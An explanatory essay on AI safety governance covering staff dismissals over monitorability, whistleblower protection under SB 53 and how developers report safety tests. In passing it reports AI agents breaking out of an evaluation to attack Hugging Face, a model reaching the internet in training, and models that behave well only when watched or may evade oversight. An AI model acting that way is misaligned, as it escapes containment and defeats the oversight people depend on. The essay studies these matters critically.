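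In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public after those channels fail. They added that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was legal.

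Platformer said the warnings lacked detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. That complaint looks stronger now because Rosie Campbell later described in court what seems to be the same episode. The signatories had said that confidentiality agreements limited what they could say, so the lack of detail was not good evidence that they had nothing to report.

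OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. The Free Press Journal reports that Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign and wrote a critical memo, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. thezvi cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side and that OpenAI had not replied more than a week later. An outsider would need to see the document and the rule he allegedly broke to judge the dismissal.

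### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three wanted to preserve monitorability, people's ability to check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to protect this ability, and Wang was a co-author. New designs might weaken this ability by letting models do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. OpenAI's researchers had recently relied on written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

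A Wall Street Journal report, carried in full by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, and later helped write a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

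METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for its investigation of the break-in. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, exchanged messages with him through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app. Korbak had also complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

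On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

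The three say that OpenAI never put its reasons in writing. The table gives the reasons they say they heard, with their replies.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised his contact with Greenblatt, and board members and executives supported his work |
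| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for their views. In a note that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but did not describe it, which made the accusation no easier to check.

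The order of events partly supports OpenAI's account. A news story about a secret design appeared, the company looked for the source, and it then dismissed people who had been in contact with its suspect. The three had also been arguing about monitorability for months without losing their jobs. A company may reasonably object when staff discuss its work with an outsider in disappearing messages, because nobody can later check what they shared. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with it in November.

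The researchers have good grounds for suspicion too. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the reasons for the dismissals looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at once. OpenAI also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so the only publicly stated reason for her dismissal is the general charge of mishandling information.

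A third possibility, given the leak inquiry, is that OpenAI treated close contact with outside safety experts as a sign of disloyalty, rather than punishing the researchers for their opinions. Balesni seems to consider this possible. He wrote on X that part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation by paranoid and exhausted people. Treating contact this way could affect evaluation integrity much as deliberate retaliation would, because employees would learn to avoid the people who check their employer's tests.

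### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the information OpenAI believes each researcher mishandled. According to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, wrote that the type of information matters a great deal in judging such a damaging step, though he does not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. OpenAI had a strong case if Balesni sent Greenblatt a description of Astra's design, but a weak one if he sent a general proposal with the secrets removed.

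The rules in force at the time matter almost as much. According to Financial Express, the researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI was developing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation. A written ban on using Signal with METR, dated before Korbak's messages, would support OpenAI, while evidence that his managers knew about the messages and did not object would support Korbak. It would also help to know whether other employees had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, and whether any manager had discussed removing the three before The Information's story appeared.

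OpenAI holds most of these records and has published none of them. Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist. Without them, OpenAI cannot show what the researchers wrote, and the researchers cannot show that it was harmless. An independent investigator could examine the remaining evidence without publishing secrets. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and its internal safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could probably question the people involved, but only in private.

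The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. They have an interest in saying this, but the fear would be rational even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they will avoid it. Wang particularly worries that staff will not tell auditors "what's really going on".

Anthropic announced a clearer rule for its own staff in October. Under a new agreement with METR, it told employees to share information with METR's embedded evaluators except in listed categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). But the exception for architectures covers the subject that worried the three researchers at OpenAI, since a model's architecture can determine how much of its reasoning people can read. An Anthropic employee could presumably show METR that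 a model had become harder to monitor, but could not explain the design change that caused it.

### The head of OpenAI's safety reports resigns

Two days after the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the company's 2025 framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches. thezvi identifies him as the lead writer of Astra's system card.

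Robinson complains that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and cannot take enough care at that speed, but he does not accuse it of falsifying those reports. As evidence he cites incidents that were already public, including the break-in at Hugging Face. He also cites the model that reached the internet during training in September, because OpenAI's monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff.

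His public account supports earlier staff complaints about rushed testing, and he was responsible for the reports. However, it includes no new example of a shortened test or missing result that outsiders could check against a system card. He may be under confidentiality obligations, or the reports may have accurately described work he considered inadequate.

He blames iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, learning from its failures and then improving its safeguards. In an NPR interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. Miles Brundage, who formerly led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the term. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise,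 but he objects when they release products with flaws they already know about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a "massive success", and that if further progress had become too dangerous, the company had learned this through iterative deployment. That is a fair defence of the early releases, but it doesn't justify launching a product after tests have found the problem.

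Robinson wants AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields. He writes that he never knowingly met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also thinks governments could require AI companies to build in redundancy. He told NPR that a tired airport mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash, because other safeguards catch the mistake. In safety evaluations, redundancy could mean having a second team repeat any test that decides a release, so that one hurried tester or manager could not lose the result.

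He also proposes that companies not build much more capable models until new research shows how to make them behave safely when nobody is watching. He calls this a problem of science rather than engineering, because nobody yet knows how to solve it. Borrowed safety practices would help with ordinary mistakes, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, but much less with a model that recognises a test and behaves well only until it ends.

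OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it also pauses training or holds back models when necessary and is expanding its work with outside evaluators, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support his point about holding back. But in the reported reply, he did not address Robinson's claim about missing expertise, which OpenAI could easily have rebutted by naming a few engineers from aviation or nuclear power.

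Some readers online focused on Robinson's money, arguing that people who resign over safety should disclose how much company stock they have sold. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm. An employee's wealth has no bearing on whether their criticism is correct, but rich employees risk less by speaking out. This suggests that outsiders hear too little from junior staff, who may have run the tests themselves but can't afford to lose their jobs.

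Robinson left because he thought OpenAI was moving too fast for him to change its culture from within, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. An employee who wants to correct one report before it is published needs a way to object without resigning.

### Protection for employees

OpenAI created an anonymous hotline in 2024 and has a policy against retaliation. That year Senator Schatz's office wrote to the company, noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asking whether it did the same. A company policy is useful when managers want to follow it, but an employee cannot rely on it much if she is complaining about the managers who apply it.

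California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or a breach of the statute to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the developer has broken the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to their directors at least once a quarter.

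The statute covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Testers should qualify, but a writer or product manager might not, even one who knew that a test had been removed from the system card. A broader California law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report suspected violations of law.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. In the case of the October dismissals, the warnings about monitorability that Korbak and Balesni gave their managers might count as protected reports, but messages to METR would not, because the statute does not list outside evaluators as recipients. If the researchers sued over the internal warnings and showed that these were protected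 and contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to present evidence that it has so far kept private.

### A lawful but misleading system card

Suppose a tester works for the hypothetical developer whose model completed thirty of forty simulated break-ins, but only three with its refusal training switched on. Next Tuesday the company will publish a system card that reports only the lower number. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company's lawyers have correctly concluded that break-ins of this kind would not do that much harm, so the card is lawful, though it will still mislead most of its readers.

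The tester can object to her manager, but SB 53 protects her only if she reasonably believes that the card is illegal or that the danger is catastrophic. If the lawyers have convinced her that neither is true, she loses that protection. A colleague who hasn't read their advice and reasonably suspects a violation would be safer making the same complaint. The anonymous channel has the same limits and is too slow, because the first monthly update could arrive weeks after the launch.

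At OpenAI, she could write to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the committee, so she would have at least two technically expert readers. But it is unclear how quickly the committee normally hears bad news. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the summer's breaches and what role it had played.

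She could also approach an embedded evaluator, who would understand why the missing thirty matters. At OpenAI, though, Apollo Research's terms could rule out a confidential conversation, and the October dismissals would make her hesitate to send a private message. SB 53 would not protect her if she told a journalist. She could resign and criticise the company, which at OpenAI would no longer put her equity at risk, but she would probably still have to keep the unpublished score confidential.

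The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would help her more. It would protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the danger fell short of a catastrophe on the scale California requires. A report that a model can break into company networks might well qualify, but a complaint that the card was misleading might still not if it didn't claim the model was dangerous.

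Another federal proposal, a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, could weaken her protection. According to Wiblin, it would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests or to report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties but kept its whistleblower rules, employees could still report catastrophic dangers but would have far fewer violations of the statute to report.

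None of these laws or proposals would let the tester confidentially report the missing score to an outside evaluator. Companies could allow this in their contracts with little risk to their secrets, because embedded evaluators have already agreed to confidentiality. The evaluator could then ask the company for both scores before Tuesday without revealing who had mentioned them.

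## Safety reports and company promises, counted across the industry

Unlike employees, who may know that a score is missing from a system card, outsiders have to compare what a developer published with what it promised to publish. Most large developers made such promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and researchers have since tried to count how many the developers kept.

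### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the wording. The companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope". The testers had to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The companies also promised to publish each model's capabilities, significant limitations and the safety evaluations they had run, except for details too dangerous to release.

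The commitments set no deadline for these reports. A company could publish one a year after launch and still keep its word.

It is also unclear which models the promise covers. The July text applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every major model since then. If the frontier moves with the market, the promise covers only models more powerful than everything already on sale, and a company that always launches the second-best model would never have to publish a report. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

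Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including xAI and the French developer Mistral, neither of which had signed the White House commitments. The companies promised to assess the risks of frontier models before release, to publish frontier safety frameworks, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to Fortune (2025), Google also agreed in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

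### Four launches

The table compares four launches since then. All the companies involved had signed at least one of the two agreements.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | Company's reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None widely reported |
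| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026, with access at first for selected security partners | October 2026 | Google was widening access gradually |

The strength of OpenAI's reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 depends on how one reads the word "current". If it refers to the models of July 2023, OpenAI owed the public a report, because GPT-4.1 was plainly more powerful than those models. OpenAI has a reasonable case if the word refers to the models on sale in April 2025, because its own o1 was already better at hard reasoning.

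But an exemption based on a model's power doesn't account for how many people use it or how it behaves. Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025 and counted it among OpenAI's most widely used models. In those tests, GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than o3, which OpenAI treated as a frontier model. OpenAI would therefore have had something important to report in a system card for GPT-4.1, even though it was the less powerful model.

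Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weaker excuse. The White House text has no exception for experimental models, and a model that anyone can use is a public release whatever its developer calls it. Google had also described the model as its most intelligent, so it could hardly argue that the release was too minor to count.

Google has a better defence on testing. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed its evaluations, including what it called "assurance evaluations", before releasing the model, and that a report was "forthcoming". If so, Google kept its promise to test and was late only in publishing the report, for which no deadline had been set. For about three weeks, though, outsiders had only the spokesperson's word for this. When the report came out, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released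 safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

xAI took twice as long with Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared six weeks after the launch. It gives evaluation results for both the consumer product and the version sold to businesses, and describes the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. xAI had not signed at the White House, so only the Seoul promise of openness about risk assessments applied, and by August xAI had arguably kept it. The promise may not have been what prompted the card, however. European duties for general-purpose AI models had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI states in the card that the evaluations cover the product it offers in the EU. The timing may be a coincidence.

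Google handled Argon much better than it had handled Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published on 30 September 2026, described the model as "rolling out soon". *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (The Indian Express) reports that Google first gave access to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's hacking skills, and that Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Google's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. It was late, as the Gemini 2.5 Pro report had been at three weeks, but far fewer people could use Argon at the start, and the public could read the report while Google was still deciding how widely to offer the model.

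### Argon's 217 pages

Google's safety reports have grown quickly. In November 2025 Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, a separate document on severe risks, alongside the usual model card. For Argon, thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. He approves of the length, and the report includes unfavourable results. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that it was close to being able to evade human oversight. Google had left such results from before safeguards out of its model card for Gemini 1.5.

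"Approaching" is a cautious word, since a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. But it is much more useful than another phrase thezvi found in the model card, where Google writes that Argon's red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers who don't know those thresholds learn only that Google decided to launch. Elsewhere in the safety report, thezvi also often found scores he couldn't interpret.

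Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about three of the roughly 34 pages in its assessment of misuse risks to independent outside testing, judging by its contents list. There is about one page on biological and chemical weapons, one on cyberattacks and one on manipulation. The outside testers may have done far more work than three pages can describe, but readers will have to rely mostly on Google's account of its own tests.

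thezvi's most serious criticism concerns comparisons. He accuses Google of comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so that Argon always wins. He considers sycophancy the clearest case and says there are several others. Each comparison could be accurate, but a reader would never learn where the new model was worse than one of its predecessors.

This choice can hide declines, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model does better than each of two older models on 90% of safety tests, and its results against the two are independent. If the developer runs 20 tests and always compares the new model with the same older one, readers will see it do worse on about two of them. If the developer picks the more flattering comparison for each test, the new model will look worse only when it loses to both, which happens on 1% of tests. Readers will then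 see an average of 0.2 declines per 20 tests, so most such reports will show none.

The model in this example is better overall, and thezvi similarly calls Argon clearly much stronger than 3.8 Flash. Selective reporting mainly hides the few tests on which a good model got worse, which are the results that readers concerned with safety most need.

His account of the report's summary supports part of the charge, since the comparison model does change. Google compares Argon with 3.1 Pro on forbidden content but with 3.8 Flash on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That alone does not show that Google chose the comparisons to flatter Argon. 3.1 Pro is a larger model and 3.8 Flash is more recent, so there are reasons to use either, and Google may not have run every test on both. To prove the charge, someone would have to show that Argon did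 worse than the omitted model on sycophancy or another test. Google could settle the question by publishing all three models' scores for every test and marking any it had not measured.

### Sixteen companies and thirty points

A single launch may not be typical, so Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House AI commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for evidence only in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every item, and the whole team settled disagreements.

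The companies earned 53.3% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one item out of thirty, which means very little because the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of all the scores. The gap between the leaders and Apple is too large for such disagreement to explain, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

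Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. Many got full marks because they made no models that generate sound or images, and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' files from theft, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed scores. The average is 16.7% with Palantir at zero and 22.9% with Palantir at 100%. A company may score low for an innocent reason, since describing its security in detail may help a thief.

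The scores for testing and reporting bear most directly on whether companies publish unfavourable results.

| Company | Red-teaming | Public reporting | All commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| Google | 67% | 86% | 77% |
| Meta | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 71% | 73% |
| Apple | 0% | 14% | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 35% | 64% | 53% |

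Within public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the market, since describing a model's capabilities also advertises it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven mostly build products on other companies' models, so they may have had fewer tests of their own to report. Even so, companies were much more likely to report information that helped them sell their products.

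The researchers gave a company zero if they found no public evidence, even if it had done the work in private and had never promised to publish it. They were lenient in most other ways. A company could earn a point with one constructive step, even if it also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The average of 53% could therefore understate or overstate what companies actually did.

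None of the four launches in the earlier table affected these scores, because the evidence ends in December 2024. A new count by the same method might also miss some of those launches, because Wang and colleagues judged each company mainly by its flagship model, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI could keep its point for reporting safety evaluations without publishing a system card for a model with millions of users.

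The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies making such promises publish a report six months later on what they did to fulfil each one. Anthropic has come closest, with a web page listing its commitments and what it has done about them.

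### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The most relevant area here is risk assessment, whose six indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether outsiders test its models before release.

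| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letters exaggerate some differences, because the institute rounds scores down. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI lost the C+ it had received the previous winter because it scored 0.02 too low. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, so on a slightly different scale two companies would have failed instead of three.

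The weights affect the overall scores more than rounding does. The reviewers decided how much each indicator counted within an area, and the six areas count equally towards the overall score. Testing is therefore worth one-sixth of the total, as much as a company's strategy for surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. xAI scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment but ranks below both overall. For readers who mainly want to know whether companies test their models, the risk assessment row of the institute's report is more useful than the headline grades.

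Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel of less worried experts might well have given higher grades for the same evidence, though people who worry about a danger may be better at spotting weak precautions.

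Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who let anyone download their models. Its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need, so it may be unfair to judge Mistral by the controls it keeps itself. That complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain an F for risk assessment, because a developer can test a model for dangerous skills before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such tests matter more for a downloadable model, since its developer can't withdraw it later.

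The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the grades. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which fits the company's handling of Grok Code Fast 1. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a launch independently of its executives. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. These comments all concern who has to act on a bad result, which a count of published tests does not show.

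### Tests that no count can find

The hypothetical developer from earlier published its model's score of three break-ins with safeguards and left out the thirty without them. It would still do well in these counts, and would probably get the White House scoring's point for reporting safety evaluations. A rival that published the thirty would get the same point. A third company that ran every test, found the danger and delayed its launch, but published nothing, would get zero, although it had treated the result more responsibly than the first developer.

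The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can judge the quality of a report as well as whether it exists, so they might give the rival a better grade. But they too depend on what companies disclose. The institute cannot verify most of it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It admits that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. Companies can fill some of the gaps by answering its survey, but four of the nine did not reply.

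OpenAI's result shows how much public documents can leave out. The institute ranked the company first for risk assessment because of its broad range of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. The evidence for that ranking ended on 3 June 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of those evaluations and attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known that executives had already dismissed private warnings about unmonitored tests. They were probably right that OpenAI tested for more dangers than its competitors, but they could not tell from the public documents whether it ran those tests safely or listened to the people who ran them.

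Grades can discourage disclosure. One of the index's new indicators covers publicly reported safety incidents and how the company responded to them. In July, Anthropic searched its own test records and announced the break-ins it found. A company that never searches its records has no such incidents to report. Reviewers can give credit for a good response, but unless they give a lot, a company may get a better grade by not searching.

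Other trackers share these limits. The research group SaferAI, which updated its ratings in July 2026, grades what companies write in their frontier safety frameworks. These ratings can reveal a vague threshold, but a company could score well and then ignore its framework. Two websites run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined developers' safety practices and claims more closely, but according to the institute, he last updated them in September 2025. A report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compares what companies told governments about themselves.

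A more useful count would follow individual tests from one system card to the next. For each developer, researchers would list every test in the last report and check whether the new report repeats it, replaces it with another test of the same danger, or omits it without explanation. They could do the same with comparison models, which would settle thezvi's complaint about Argon. Using only published reports, this method would catch a developer that reported eighteen break-ins last year and only a quiz this year, but it would miss a test that a company ran once and never mentioned.

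## Laws that hold developers to their testing plans

The White House and Seoul commitments set no penalty for developers that broke them. California introduced one in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Under the law, each large developer writes its own plan, and the state can fine it for not following that plan. The law does not require any particular test. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required safety testing of some models before release.

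### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, reviews the results before a release, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risk from models that only its staff use.

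The statute requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer can choose easy tests and high thresholds. Unless its own framework requires it, the developer doesn't have to test the exact version of the model it releases or try seriously to draw out what the model can do.

The reporting rules are firmer. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must by then have published summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and stated how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Google's delay of about three weeks in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model had used enough computing power. There is no exception for "experimental" releases. But a summary can leave out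 a lot, and the duty covers only assessments made under the framework, so a company might not have to include an alarming result from a test that the framework did not call for.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. That would help an investigator who later suspected that a company had removed an unfavourable result for some other reason.

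The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also added the good-faith exemption and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential.

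A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. The newsletter modelrepublic argues that such a fine does little to deter anyone. A court's finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might worry its customers and investors more than the fine would. The statute also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach affecting several models could cost more than $1 million.

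### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the new duty began within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's framework, a High rating in this area triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally. Nolan (2026) explains in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* that these safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them.

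The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the modelrepublic newsletter, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group interpreted the High rating as enough to require them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports the factual part of the accusation. OpenAI was monitoring internal use only after it happened, and admitted that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

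OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the same system card, published with the model. It said there that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. In reply to the accusation, a spokesperson said that substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

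OpenAI's version makes sense as safety policy, because a model that hacks well but loses track of its plans after an hour is much less likely to sabotage a company. But SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it published, and it's doubtful that an unstated intention can change what that framework requires. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework, though an honest mistake might well reduce the fine.

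OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it admitted it had no robust test, relied on substitutes such as the coding benchmark TerminalBench, and concluded that the safeguards were not required. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

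Some evidence supported that caution. OpenAI reports in the system card that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts had set up the work, so this doesn't prove that the model could have carried out a long sabotage campaign by itself. The Midas Project made a similar argument based on an earlier, less capable OpenAI model, which had already achieved the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently.

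Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said that if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in later versions of the framework, but the April 2025 version still appears to be in force.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on this complaint seems to have followed. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so no court has decided whether a company can defend itself by explaining what it meant to write.

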